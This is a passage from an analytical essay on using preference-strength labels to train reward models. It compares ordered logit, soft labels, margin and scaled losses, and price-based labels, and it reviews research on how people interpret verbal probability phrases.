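$$P(\Delta \mid \text{label}) \propto P(\text{label} \mid \Delta)\,P(\Delta)$$

The last factor is how common each gap is in the dataset, so it depends on which pairs the company collected and not on what the words mean.

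Two hypothetical datasets each contain 1,000 pairs, with one label per pair and the same thresholds as before. In "even" pairs the gap is 0, and people split 50 to 50. In "clear" pairs the gap is 2, and 88% prefer the same response. Annotators use "slightly better", in either direction, for 39% of even pairs and 24% of clear ones. The table shows how often a second person, asked only to choose between the two responses, picks the one the label favours.

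| | 800 even pairs, 200 clear | 200 even pairs, 800 clear |
|---|---|---|
| "Slightly better" labels | 360 | 271 |
| Second person agrees | 53% | 67% |
| "Much better" labels | 131 | 239 |
| Second person agrees | 65% | 83% |

The annotators behave identically in both datasets, yet agreement is higher for "slightly better" in the second than for "much better" in the first. A company that measured these percentages on one dataset couldn't safely apply them to the next, especially if its newer chatbots produced responses closer in quality.

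The ribbon data show the same effect. When the secretaries compared ribbons 3 and 4, all 12 strong preferences were for ribbon 3. When they compared ribbons 1 and 5, seven expressed a strong preference, four for one ribbon and three for the other.

This is a problem for soft labels in particular. Suppose a developer uses Apple's three highest targets, 0.75, 0.85 and 0.95, and counts ties as 0.5. With the example thresholds, the average label is 0.65 at a gap of 1, where the true share is 0.73, and 0.85 at a gap of 3, where the true share is 0.95. Other percentages would change these averages, but if ordered logit describes annotators correctly, no fixed set strictly between 0 and 1 can satisfy the unbiasedness condition for all pairs. The average label is a weighted sum of logistic curves, each centred on a threshold, and it equals σ(Δ) at every gap only if all the weight is on a threshold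 at zero. That requires counting every preference for A as 1 and every preference for B as 0, with no ties.

### Benchmarks and held-out ratings

Afsharrad and colleagues trained reward models on NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, starting from three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They compared their method with soft labels, Meta's margin loss and NVIDIA's scaled loss. The table shows their method's accuracy at picking the better response on two benchmarks, alongside that of the best older method in each case.

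| Training data and starting model | RM-Bench: symmetric ordered logit | RM-Bench: best older method | RewardBench: symmetric ordered logit | RewardBench: best older method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, Llama | 65.1% | 65.7% (margin) | 84.3% | 80.2% (margin) |
| HelpSteer2, Mistral | 64.7% | 63.0% (scaled) | 77.9% | 80.0% (scaled) |
| HelpSteer2, Zephyr | 63.7% | 62.7% (soft labels) | 76.8% | 80.7% (soft labels) |
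| HelpSteer3, Llama | 67.6% | 67.3% (scaled) | 80.7% | 80.5% (soft labels) |
| HelpSteer3, Mistral | 60.1% | 62.0% (margin) | 74.9% | 75.6% (scaled) |
| HelpSteer3, Zephyr | 61.5% | 60.9% (margin) | 76.4% | 73.0% (scaled) |

Symmetric ordered logit beats the best older method in seven of the twelve comparisons, and it beats soft labels in eleven. Across all twelve, its average lead is 4.3 percentage points over soft labels, 2.0 over the margin loss and 1.8 over the scaled loss. Each result comes from a single random seed, though, so differences of a few points may be chance. The results are decent evidence that symmetric ordered logit works better than the soft labels tested, but weak evidence that it works better than the other two methods.

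Predicting the ratings themselves tests the thresholds fairly directly, whereas benchmark accuracy doesn't test them. On 448 held-out pairs from HelpSteer2, symmetric ordered logit predicted the exact label 29.7% of the time and came within one level 72.5% of the time. The paper's other figures, about 55% and 85%, are for validation data from HelpSteer3.

Noise limits how often any method can predict the exact label, so an exact accuracy of 29.7% is less poor than it sounds. In the worked example, someone who knew the true gap and thresholds would still guess the exact label only 26% of the time. A bigger concern is that accuracy on the HelpSteer2 training pairs was 60.2%, about twice as high, which means the model had partly memorized its training labels.

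Afsharrad and colleagues also fitted thresholds to the older reward models after training. With these thresholds, the models predicted the exact label for 11% to 16% of the held-out pairs, and Afsharrad and colleagues conclude that rewards and thresholds must be learned together. Two of the three older models did worse than picking one of the seven labels at random, which would be right 14% of the time. The comparison may be unfair, because the thresholds were fitted to reward gaps on the training pairs, which are probably larger than gaps on new pairs. Fitting them to a separate set of pairs would be a better test.

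The labels are not purely ordinal, because NVIDIA averages the ratings, which treats the steps between categories as equal. Its scale has no tie option, so a zero in the data comes from people who disagreed about which response was better. Ordered logit, however, treats that zero as a judgment that the two responses are about the same.

The paper's claim of better calibration is based on the size of mistakes. On RewardBench, a model trained on plain wins made 433 errors with an average reward gap of 3.83, while ordered logit made 282 errors with an average gap of 0.50. Neither the number of errors nor their size measures calibration directly. The drop in errors is meaningful, but the drop in their size is harder to interpret because the penalty on thresholds also holds down the rewards, which shrinks every gap, including those on pairs the model ranks correctly.

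In another experiment, Afsharrad and colleagues corrupted the training labels to imitate annotators who overstate or understate their preferences. Even when they moved every label by one level, accuracy on RewardBench was 84.6%, compared with 84.3% for clean labels. But each label moved up or down at random, so the errors tended to cancel. The benchmark also checks only which response is preferred, and a one-level move never reverses that. Replacing half the labels with random ones reduced accuracy to 75.7%. The experiment doesn't cover the more worrying case, in which some annotators consistently overstate and others consistently understate.

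### One set of thresholds for everyone

The main objection to the method is that it assumes all annotators share the same thresholds. Suppose the reward gap is 1 and a typical annotator has thresholds at 0.5, 1.5 and 3. This annotator says "much better" 12% of the time. Someone with thresholds half as large says it 38% of the time, and someone with thresholds twice as large says it less than 1% of the time.

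If all three annotators rate a random mix of prompts, their differences mostly add noise. If the annotator who gives the strongest ratings rates all the coding prompts, the reward model will overestimate how much coding answers differ in quality. Shared thresholds can correct for a habit that every annotator has, but not for one tied to a particular kind of prompt.

Statisticians have for decades had models that let thresholds differ between people. Cattelan describes models that sort consumers into groups with different thresholds, or let thresholds vary with a person's characteristics and a random personal component. Böckenholt (2001), in *Thresholds and Intransitivities in Pairwise Judgments*, developed a multilevel model for comparisons with three possible answers, including one for people who are indifferent or undecided. A developer could add personal thresholds to ordered logit in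 the same way, given enough ratings from each annotator and a record of who gave them. Averaged labels like those in HelpSteer2 combine ratings from several people, so the developer would have to use the individual ratings instead.

More recent work offers partial substitutes. *Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025) introduces a dataset of mental healthcare questions annotated by clinicians. It adds an offset and a slope for each annotator to the Bradley–Terry model, but fits them to wins and losses. *PEBS* (Raj, 2026) leaves the reward model unchanged and fits an offset and a slope for each person to convert the model's scores into that person's ratings. People with few ratings get an offset and a slope close to the average. On PRISM, where people score chatbot responses from 0 to 100, this reduced the prediction error by 8.6% compared with using one conversion for everybody.

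Most of that gain probably wouldn't carry over to strength ratings. Adjusting only the offsets reduced the error by 7.5%, while adjusting only the slopes reduced it by 0.7%. An offset is a person's tendency to score everything high or low, and it cancels out when the same person compares two responses. On MultiPref, a dataset with ordered preference categories, Raj found an improvement of only 0.5%, although a formula had predicted 18%. Raj attributes the shortfall to the method's assumption of normally distributed variation, which ordered categories violate.

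*ResponseRank* avoids thresholds. It ranks comparisons by strength within a group, such as all those by one annotator, and trains the reward model to give stronger preferences larger reward gaps. An annotator's "much better" would count as stronger than the same person's "slightly better", without any assumption about how other annotators use those labels. In simulations where annotators responded at different speeds, the method matched ordinary Bradley–Terry training with 61% to 83% of the data. The simulations used response times, which rarely tie, while a scale with three strengths produces many ties.

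### Strong disagreement and mild consensus

Even with personal thresholds, ordered logit would still use one number, the reward gap, to explain both how strongly people feel and how much they agree. The goldfish poems and the misspelled copy show that these can differ. Suppose everyone rates one poem or the other "much better", while everyone rates one version of the misspelled pair "slightly better" and 98% favour the original. The table shows the share that each method would recover from many ratings of the same pair, using the example thresholds and soft labels of 0.95 and 0.65.

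| Pair | True share | Plain votes | Soft labels | Ordered logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two goldfish poems | 55% | 55% | 55% | 82% |
| A poem and its misspelled copy | 98% | 98% | 64% | 72% |

For the goldfish poems, ordered logit does much worse than soft labels. A "much better" label keeps pushing the gap wider with almost full force until the gap is close to 3, so the 55% majority outweighs the minority until the gap reaches 1.55. For the misspelled copy, the labels keep the gap near the middle of the "slightly better" band, but with these thresholds the method can't predict that more than 24% of people will rate the same response "slightly better", let alone 98%.

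Thresholds learned from a real dataset would differ from these, but they would still be the same for every pair in it. Cattelan mentions models whose thresholds depend on the items being compared, which could help if a developer had enough ratings per pair to estimate those thresholds.

A different approach is to have the reward model represent divided opinion. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (Chen et al., 2026) introduces the Ordinal Probabilistic Reward Model, which gives each response a probability for every point on a quality scale instead of a single score. The probability of preferring A is the chance that a rating drawn for A exceeds one drawn for B. The highest average score the paper reports across four benchmarks is 74.2, compared with 71.3 for GPT-4o. "Ordinal" describes the model's output, not the preference labels, which are plain wins and losses. An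 optional second method adds labels of "good", "normal" or "bad" for single responses.

This model can represent a poem that some readers love and others dislike, but it draws a reader's ratings of two poems independently. Suppose each goldfish poem gets a 9 from its admirers and a 2 from everyone else. Under the model, the rhyming poem would get the higher rating with probability 0.55 × 0.55, or 30%, and the other poem with probability 20%, leaving a tie half the time. Real readers almost never rate the two equally, because those who love one poem are the ones who dislike the other.

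## The case for reading ratings as the size of a quality difference

Nearly everyone would choose a poem over a copy with a misspelled word, and correct medical advice over advice that could injure them. If ratings measure the size of a quality difference, annotators should call the first difference slight and the second large, even though the votes are the same. "Much better" then describes how much the difference matters, and developers can measure agreement separately by counting votes.

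NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 data give some support to reading ratings as the size of a quality difference. Before comparing two responses, annotators scored the helpfulness of each on a five-point scale. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 between the difference in those scores and the strength of the preference, and in 93% of the strongest preferences the scores differed by 3 or 4 points. The same people gave the scores and the preferences, so some of the correlation may come from a wish to be consistent. The same pattern would also appear if annotators were rating how sure they were and felt surer when the difference was larger.

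### Two developers with the same data

*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) argues that developers need to know the size of each improvement because training involves trade-offs. In its example, Model A corrects a critical medical error on one prompt, and Model B has better spelling and style on two others. B wins two prompts out of three. But if the correction is worth 100 and each of B's improvements is worth 0.2, A is far better overall.

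Their main theorem is that no algorithm that is given only which response is better on each prompt can pick the developer's favourite model for every possible set of preferences and every possible set of models. The proof needs only two models and two prompts, to which the table adds invented values.

| | Better medical answer | Better-written answer | Value of the medical improvement | Value of the writing improvement | Preferred model |
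|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer 1 | Model A | Model B | 100 | 0.2 | Model A |
| Developer 2 | Model A | Model B | 1 | 5 | Model B |

The two developers agree about every response, so they produce identical datasets. Any algorithm must therefore give both of them the same model, and that model is wrong for one of them. Collecting more comparisons doesn't help, because the developers would agree on those too.

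The theorem matters only if the developer can't train a model that gives the better response on both prompts. Whitfill and Slocum argue that such conflicts are common. They followed 100 validation examples through a DPO run and found that 27% ended with a higher loss than they started with, although the average loss fell. Some of those examples may be mislabeled pairs or ordinary failures to generalize, and knowing the size of each improvement wouldn't fix either problem.

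The theorem also assumes that people always choose the response they prefer. If their choices instead vary in the way the Bradley–Terry model describes, a developer could calculate the reward gap from the share of votes and use it as the size of the quality difference. Whitfill and Slocum reply that in a version of the spelling and medical examples, both improvements win close to 100% of votes, so vote shares can't distinguish them. They add that each pair usually gets only one comparison, which isn't enough to estimate a share.

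The same proof undermines Likert-type scales. Under NVIDIA's guidelines, correcting a wrong capital city and correcting a wrong drug dose both count as "much better". Two developers could agree on all such labels and still disagree about which error matters more. Whitfill and Slocum themselves reject these scales as measurements, because a 5 out of 5 isn't five times as good as a 1 out of 5. Their theorem is a good reason to measure the size of improvements, but it doesn't justify treating existing ratings as such measurements.

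Whitfill and Slocum consider one developer's preferences and set aside the problem of combining many people's. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) addresses that problem by studying whether comparisons contain enough information to achieve high average utility across users. It defines distortion as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility a method achieves. Suppose 60% of users get 1 unit of benefit from response A and none from B, while 40% get 3 units from B and none from A. A wins the vote, but its average benefit is 0.6 and B's is 1.2, so a method that chooses A has a distortion of 2.

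### Adding a margin

Meta used strength labels to enlarge reward gaps when it built Llama 2 in 2023. Its loss subtracts a margin $m$ from the gap between the chosen and the rejected response:

$$L = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}} - m)$$

A stronger label gets a larger margin, so the model needs a larger gap between the two responses' scores to reach the same loss. Meta tried two sets of margins and, on its own test data, measured how often the helpfulness reward model agreed with annotators' choices.

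| Margins, from strongest to weakest label | "Significantly better" pairs | "Negligibly better / unsure" pairs | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1% | 54.5% | 62.5% |
| 1, 2/3, 1/3, 0 | 80.4% | 55.0% | 63.0% |
| 3, 2, 1, 0 | 80.7% | 54.3% | 62.9% |

The gain was at most 1.6 percentage points on the clearest pairs and half a point overall. Margins, especially large ones, also pushed the scores toward two extremes. Meta saw this as a reason to work on calibration, since reinforcement learning can be sensitive to changes in the distribution of rewards.

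The margin also changes what the reward gap means as a probability. Suppose a share $p$ of annotators prefers A, and everyone uses the same label, so the margin is $m$ in both directions. The loss is lowest at the gap $\Delta$ where the two groups' labels pull equally hard:

$$p\,\sigma(m - \Delta) = (1 - p)\,\sigma(m + \Delta)$$

With no margin, this gives $\sigma(\Delta) = p$, as it should. With $p = 0.75$, a margin of 1 raises the best gap from 1.10 to 1.78, and a developer who applies the usual formula to that larger gap gets 86%. The table shows the results for both of Meta's sets when the true share is 75%.

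| Label used by both sides | Smaller margins: best gap | Implied probability | Larger margins: best gap | Implied probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligibly better / unsure | 1.10 | 75% | 1.10 | 75% |
| Slightly better | 1.29 | 78% | 1.78 | 86% |
| Better | 1.52 | 82% | 2.71 | 94% |
| Significantly better | 1.78 | 86% | 3.70 | 98% |

This isn't an error if the gap is supposed to measure quality, but the margin loss doesn't measure quality well either. Suppose 98% of annotators prefer the correctly spelled poem and 98% prefer the correct medical advice. Everyone uses "slightly better" for the first pair, with a margin of 1, and the strongest label for the second, with a margin of 3. The loss is lowest at a gap of 4.87 for the spelling and 6.87 for the advice, compared with 3.89 for both under the plain loss. The margin adds about 1 to the first gap and 3 to the second, so the medical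 gap is only 1.4 times as large as the spelling gap. If all annotators prefer the same response, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, whatever label they use.

The margin is therefore a minimum that the loss encourages the gap to exceed, and the label effectively means "at least this much better". In ordered logit, $\sigma(\Delta - m)$ is the probability that the felt difference exceeds a threshold at $m$. For the strongest label, the two losses are the same if the margin equals the threshold, which is why a margin of 3 also turns the 55% split on the goldfish poems into 82%. The losses differ for weaker labels because ordered logit gives those an upper threshold as well. Afsharrad and colleagues object that developers have to choose the margins again whenever the number or definition of the labels changes.

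Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), describes a variant in which annotators score each response from 1 to 5 and the margin is the difference between the two scores, so scores of 5 and 2 give a margin of 3. Because reward gaps are log odds, using this margin equates one point of quality with one unit of log odds, although nothing about the rating scale suggests that they are equal.

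Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) attributes the decision to "diminishing improvements after data scaling". Annotators still chose among four strengths, but Meta trained only on pairs they had marked "significantly better" or "better", and treated those two levels the same.

### Multiplying the loss

For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues put the strength outside the logarithm:

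$$L = -m \log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

Here $m$ is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". Giving a pair a weight of 3 is like showing it to the model three times. Wang and colleagues argue that the margin loss can penalize a model heavily for a correct prediction. If the model scores the preferred response 1 point higher and the label is "much better", the margin loss is 2.13 and the scaled loss is 0.94.

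But training responds to the slope of the loss, not its height. The table shows how strongly one "much better" label pushes the gap up under each loss.

| Current gap in favour of the chosen response | Plain loss | Margin of 3 | Weight of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 2.86 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

At a gap of 1, the two methods produce gradients of about the same size, even though their losses differ. At the extremes, the weight produces a much larger gradient when the model is badly wrong, while the margin keeps widening the gap after the model is clearly right.

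Wang and colleagues compared the losses on RewardBench, starting from either a standard 70-billion-parameter chat model or a regression model they had already trained to predict helpfulness scores.

| Loss | From the chat model | From the regression model |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Scaled | 92.7 | 93.7 |

The regression model scored 93.0 on its own, and only the scaled loss improved on that. When training started from the chat model instead, the scaled loss did better than the plain loss on difficult chat comparisons and safety but worse on reasoning, where it scored 96.0 and the plain loss scored 97.9.

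These differences are small, and none of the losses is clearly better on this test. Wang and colleagues evaluated several checkpoints from each run and reported the one with the highest RewardBench score, so they partly selected on the test itself. They also learned after submitting the paper that 42 of their prompts overlapped with the benchmark's. Retraining the best scaled model without those prompts gave 93.3 instead of 93.7. When they used the three losses in DPO to train a chatbot directly, the scores on Arena Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, were 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9, with an uncertainty of about 3 points.

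The effect of weights on probabilities depends on whether the two sides use different labels. If a share $p$ prefers A with weight $w_A$ and the others prefer B with weight $w_B$, the scaled loss is lowest when the model predicts

$$\frac{p\,w_A}{p\,w_A + (1-p)\,w_B}$$

Suppose 75% of annotators call A "slightly better" and 25% call B "much better", with weights of 1 and 3. The weighted votes are equal (0.75 × 1 = 0.25 × 3), so the model predicts 50%. That is 25 points below the share of annotators who prefer A, but it is correct as a comparison of total benefit if "much better" really means three times as much as "slightly better".

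That last assumption has little support. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* describes INF-ORM, a reward model whose developers used weights of 10, 3 and 1, with GPT-4o judging the strength of each preference. With those weights, the same ratings would give a prediction of 23%, changing a tie into a clear win for the response that three quarters of people reject.

If both sides use the same label, the weights cancel. The spelling correction and the medical correction get the same gap, 3.89, just as they do with plain votes, so both earn the same reward when the developer trains a chatbot on these scores. The weights matter when the reward model can't fit every pair, because getting the medical pair right then reduces the loss more. Weighting therefore addresses Whitfill and Slocum's trade-off while the reward model is learning, but the score still doesn't reflect the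 size of the improvement.

The scaled loss could also work well because it reduces the influence of annotator mistakes. Wang and colleagues point out that annotators probably make more errors on slight preferences, and the loss gives those labels less weight. Meta's decision to discard slight preferences for Llama 3 could help in the same way. A higher RewardBench score can't show whether the strength ratings helped by measuring the size of the quality difference or by indicating which preferences were reliable.

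### Asking for a price

Whitfill and Slocum replace the rating with an amount of money. Labelers choose the better response and state the most they would be happy to spend to get it instead of the worse one. Unlike the steps of a rating scale, $5 is five times $1. The model then learns to make the reward gap match the stated amount, $w$, by minimizing the squared error:

$$L = (r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}} - w)^2$$

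The best gap for a pair is the average amount labelers would pay to get one response instead of the other, counting payments for the other response as negative. If labelers would pay 10 cents to fix the spelling and $50 to fix the medical advice, the gaps are 0.1 and 50. These gaps are no longer log odds. The Bradley–Terry formula converts the gap of 0.1 to a 52% chance that a person prefers the corrected spelling, when 98% of people do.

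Whitfill and Slocum prove that this method always finds the most preferred model, given accurate prices for every pair of responses. The proof assumes that an extra dollar is always worth the same to the developer, and that a model's value is the sum of its values on separate prompts.

Whitfill and Slocum collected prices for over 25,000 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Of the five labelers, some were undergraduates and some were freelancers who had rated chatbots before. They reported that giving a price took about 6% to 10% longer than choosing alone. Whitfill and Slocum divided each labeler's prices by that person's standard deviation, so that someone who gives large amounts for everything doesn't dominate.

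One randomly chosen pair with a high price, 6.34, consists of an explanation of common data structures and a response that contains only "#NAME?". A pair with a low price, 0.13, consists of two accurate explanations of the term "nuclear family", one of them more formal and informative. It makes sense that the first pair has the higher price, but "#NAME?" is a spreadsheet error message, so that comparison may reflect a damaged data file more than a poor chatbot response.

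On held-out pairs, a model trained on the prices predicted them with 56% less squared error than a model trained with DPO on the choices. Whitfill and Slocum reason that if the prices added only noise, the two errors would be similar. But the errors could differ even then, because only the model trained on prices learned to minimize squared error. Suppose a coin toss sets every price to either 1 or 3. A model trained on these prices would learn to predict 2 each time, with an average squared error of 1. A model whose gaps are also 1 or 3, but unrelated to the prices, would be right half the time and off by 2 the other half, with an average squared error of 2. The first model's error would be 50% lower even though the sizes of the prices contain no information. Comparing how well each model's gaps correlate with the prices would be a better test.

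Another of their checks has a similar weakness. They found that the distribution of prices has a sharper peak and thinner tails than a logistic distribution, and take this as evidence against the Bradley–Terry model. But the model describes how choices vary for a given pair, whereas the spread of prices across pairs depends mostly on which pairs the researchers collected.

The prices were also hypothetical. Whitfill and Slocum cite research in experimental economics that found no major difference between stated and real payments. If labelers exaggerate everything by the same factor, dividing by the standard deviation removes the exaggeration. Dividing wouldn't help if they exaggerate more about safety than about style, which seems plausible when they don't have to pay. For part of the dataset, labelers gave values relative to a reference improvement worth 1 instead of using money.

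The small number of labelers is a harder problem. Only one labeler priced each training pair, so errors can't average out within a pair, and agreement on a small separate set was about 67%. Dividing by the standard deviation also assumes that everyone's true values are equally spread out. If one labeler got most of the dangerous medical answers and another got mostly small talk, the division would make improvements in the two sets look equally important. Multiplying one person's values by a constant doesn't change which model that person prefers, but when a developer pools several people's values, the constants determine how much each person counts.

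More direct evidence comes from an experiment in which labelers judged two whole models that differed on only three prompts. Labelers compared and priced the responses, then said which model they preferred overall. In 401 cases, training on prices selected a model they liked at least as much as the alternative 90% of the time, compared with 83% for training on choices. In the 48 cases where the methods disagreed, the figures were 92% and 33%. The same people gave the prices and the final verdicts, so the test shows that their prices were consistent with their overall preferences, but not that other people would agree. Whitfill and Slocum had also piloted several versions and expanded this one after promising results. Even so, the experiment tests their theorem's central claim and suggests that ignoring the size of quality differences causes real but fairly infrequent mistakes, at least with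 three prompts.

The results for full chatbot training vary with β, a setting that controls how close the chatbot must stay to its starting point. The table shows how often the trained model ranked the preferred response higher.

| β | Trained on choices | Trained on prices | Trained on choices, weighted by price | Trained on prices, weighted by price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50.0% | 65.0% | 47.2% | 75.6% |
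| 0.1 | 51.1% | 51.6% | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| 0.25 | 34.0% | 34.0% | 22.8% | 28.2% |

Training on prices improves the weighted measure at every setting, as expected if the model concentrates on improvements with high prices. But guessing would score 50%, and most of these figures are close to that or below it. At the main setting of 0.1, training on prices did worse on differences of style (55.6% against 66.7%) and slightly better on differences of substance. In a simulation where an existing reward model supplied exact values, training on the sizes of the differences raised the average reward by 50%. This result is better evidence for the value of perfect measurements than for the value of prices from five people.

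### Comparing one preference with another

A developer can also learn about the size of quality differences without asking for numerical ratings. Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, argue that numerical strength scores are poorly calibrated, and propose asking which of two preferences is stronger. For example, an annotator who prefers the correct spelling in one pair and the correct medical advice in another would say the second preference is stronger. In training, the current reward gap for the weaker preference becomes the margin for the stronger one, so the developer doesn't have to choose margins for the labels.

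Chittepu and colleagues tested this with scores that language models had given to responses in a public dataset. They used the scores only to work out which of two preferences was stronger. One version of the method, which compared every preference with the same number of weaker ones, ranked about 8 percentage points more test pairs correctly than the best alternative. It even beat a loss that used the true score differences as margins. It gained accuracy on weak preferences and lost some on strong ones. A version that compared preferences at random ranked fewer pairs correctly, but its reward gaps followed the true score differences more closely.

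## Do people attach stable numbers to words and scale points?

A developer who counts "slightly better" as 75% assumes the phrase means about the same thing to everyone who uses it. Fixed margins, fixed weights and shared thresholds depend on a similar assumption. Psychologists have tested this assumption since the 1960s, mostly by asking people what percentage they think of when they read a word like "likely" or "probable".

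### A serious possibility

In March 1951, American intelligence agencies reported that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later, a State Department official asked Sherman Kent, who sat on the board responsible for the report, what odds the phrase meant. Kent (1964), in *Words of Estimative Probability*, recalls answering about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack, which startled the official, who had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members, who had agreed to the same wording, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

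Kent and a colleague drew up a chart that assigned a percentage to each of five phrases, such as 75% for "probable", give or take about 12 points. Some colleagues liked it, others laughed, and Kent gave up trying to get the agencies to adopt it.

Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* reports a larger survey, in which 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers chose a multiple of 10% for each phrase on a list. Wark treated a phrase as having an agreed meaning if at least 70% of the answers fell within 10 points of the most common one. "Likely" met this standard, with 83% of analysts within 10 points of the most common answer, 70%. "Serious possibility" did not, because only 49% of analysts were that close to the most common answer, and other answers formed a second cluster.

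Allowing ten points either way is a generous test, because "likely" can then mean anything from 60% to 80%. That range includes both 65% and 75%, the targets Apple assigned to two different ratings. *Probablement, Wahrscheinlich, Likely?* (Rakotondravony, Ding and Harrison, 2022) also reproduces the answers of 23 intelligence officers, credited to Kent, and those vary too.

### Similar averages, different people

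The average number that a group attaches to a word is fairly stable across studies. In 1967, Lichtenstein and Newman found an average of 72% for "likely". Willems, Albers and Smeets (*Variability in the interpretation of Dutch probability phrases*, 2019) asked 881 Dutch speakers to place 29 phrases on a slider from 0% to 100%. The Dutch word for "likely" averaged 75%. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (*Verbal probabilities*, 2019) found an average of 73% for "likely" among 924 people, most of them from English-speaking countries.

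*Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions* (Mosteller and Youtz, 1990) compiled the average probabilities that people assigned to 52 expressions across 20 studies. The participants included students, doctors and science writers, but the averages for most expressions differed only modestly between studies, so Mosteller and Youtz thought an agreed list of meanings might be feasible. *How Medical Professionals Evaluate Expressions of Probability* (Kong, Barnett and Mosteller) found almost the same medians for physicians, medical students and other professionals. Seven of its phrases fell in the same order as in an earlier study, but with different numbers.

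The main exception in the 20 studies was "possible". Some people take it literally, to mean anything that isn't impossible, while others use it for things that could just about happen. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025), a review of how people and language models express doubt, gives the word's range as 17% to 89%.

| Word | Source | Average | Spread between people |
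|---|---|---|---|
| Likely | Wintle and colleagues | 73% | Standard deviation of 13 points |
| Unlikely | Wintle and colleagues | 29% | Standard deviation of 21 points |
| Possible | Ulmer and colleagues | 42% | From 17% to 89% |

If the answers for "likely" follow a normal distribution, a standard deviation of 13 points means that two randomly chosen people differ by about 15 points on average. The difference would probably be larger without the official definitions of the words, which about three quarters of these participants could see. Answers also varied widely in other studies. In Beyth-Marom's 1982 study, the middle half of answers for "likely" ran from 55% to 85%, according to *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2026). In the Dutch survey, answers for "probable" ran from 40% to 95%.

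Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, tried to keep participants' own beliefs out of their answers. They showed 94 people sentences containing 14 different expressions of uncertainty, such as "Maria believes it is likely that her boss has two pets", and asked how probable Maria thought it was, in multiples of 5%. On average, a participant's answer had an 18% chance of matching a randomly chosen other participant's. Someone who always gave the most popular answer would have matched 28% of the time.

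These results partly support the probability reading, since the unbiasedness condition only requires the average label to be right. But when a pair has only one rating, a target of 75% might represent one person's 60% or another's 90%.

### Disagreement between people and within one person

Willems and colleagues conclude from earlier research that individuals tend to rank probability phrases in the same order each time and to interpret them in roughly the same way over time, but that interpretations differ greatly between individuals. People disagree most about phrases that stand for probabilities between 20% and 80%.

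The exact proportions are harder to establish. Belem and colleagues had each participant judge each expression twice, which would allow a direct comparison, but their main analysis pools the two answers. They also cite research that found substantial variation within individuals.

The distinction affects whether a company should pay for more answers from each person or for answers from more people. For example, the 13-point spread for "likely" could combine a 12-point spread between people with a 5-point spread in each person's own answers (12² + 5² = 13²). Averaging four answers from the same person would then reduce the spread only to 12.3 points, while averaging one answer from each of four people would reduce it to 6.5.

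Statistical training doesn't seem to remove the disagreement. The Dutch sample included 226 people who were statisticians or regularly did statistical analysis. Their averages were within 4 points of everyone else's, and they disagreed with each other about as much as the other participants did. Those other participants came through Twitter and were unusually well educated, so a more typical group might disagree more.

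Earlier studies summarized in *Qualitative propagation and scenario-based approaches to explanation of probabilistic reasoning* (Henrion and Druzdzel, 2013) found that people order probability phrases consistently but vary significantly in what they take them to mean. People also seem to know this, because they allow a wider range for someone else's "likely" than for their own. Treating one annotator's ratings as ordered categories requires consistent ordering, but using shared thresholds also requires annotators to draw the lines between categories in the same places.

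### What the sentence is about

A 1986 study by Wallsten and co-authors showed that people interpret a probability word differently depending on how common they think the event is. Willems and colleagues borrow an example from the study, which compared "It is likely that it will rain in Manchester, England, next June" with the same sentence about Barcelona. Most people will read a higher probability into the Manchester sentence because they expect more rain there.

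The Dutch survey avoided such expectations by using sentences about an unspecified plan, hotel or sports team. The average for a phrase still differed by as much as 25 points between sentences, though no sentence raised or lowered all the phrases. Training may not reduce this variation much. Weather forecasters learn fixed numbers for these words, but Wintle and colleagues cite evidence that the forecasters' interpretations vary just as much when the context changes.

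Severity also affects how people read probability words. According to Ulmer and colleagues, people read a higher probability into "possible" when the condition is deafness than when it is insomnia, even if the two are equally common. One reason is that speakers soften bad news and listeners correct for it. If severity affects rating labels in the same way, "slightly better" could imply a different probability for two answers about a drug dose than for two poems, and a developer who used the same number for both would be wrong about at least one.

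The percentages people assign to opposite words often don't add up to 100%. Lichtenstein and Newman found averages of 72% for "likely" and 18% for "unlikely", which add up to 90%. In the Dutch survey the two averages added up to 91%. Reagan, Mosteller and Youtz, in *Quantitative Meanings of Verbal Probability Expressions*, likewise found that most positive expressions are closer to 50% than their negative counterparts. People also disagree more about the negative expressions (standard deviations of 21 points versus 13). A rating scale can avoid part of this problem by offering "Response 2 is slightly better" instead of "Response 1 is slightly worse".

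Translating a phrase can also change the number people attach to it. Rakotondravony and colleagues asked 50 native speakers of each of five languages (Arabic, English, French, German and Mandarin) to color in squares on a ten-by-ten grid to match a probability phrase. Several translated phrases got clearly higher or lower numbers than the English originals. Some of the difference may come from inexact translation, since the French and German versions of "likely" were *possible* and *möglich*, which both mean "possible". Willems and colleagues cite three other studies, which compared English with French, German and Chinese and also found different averages.

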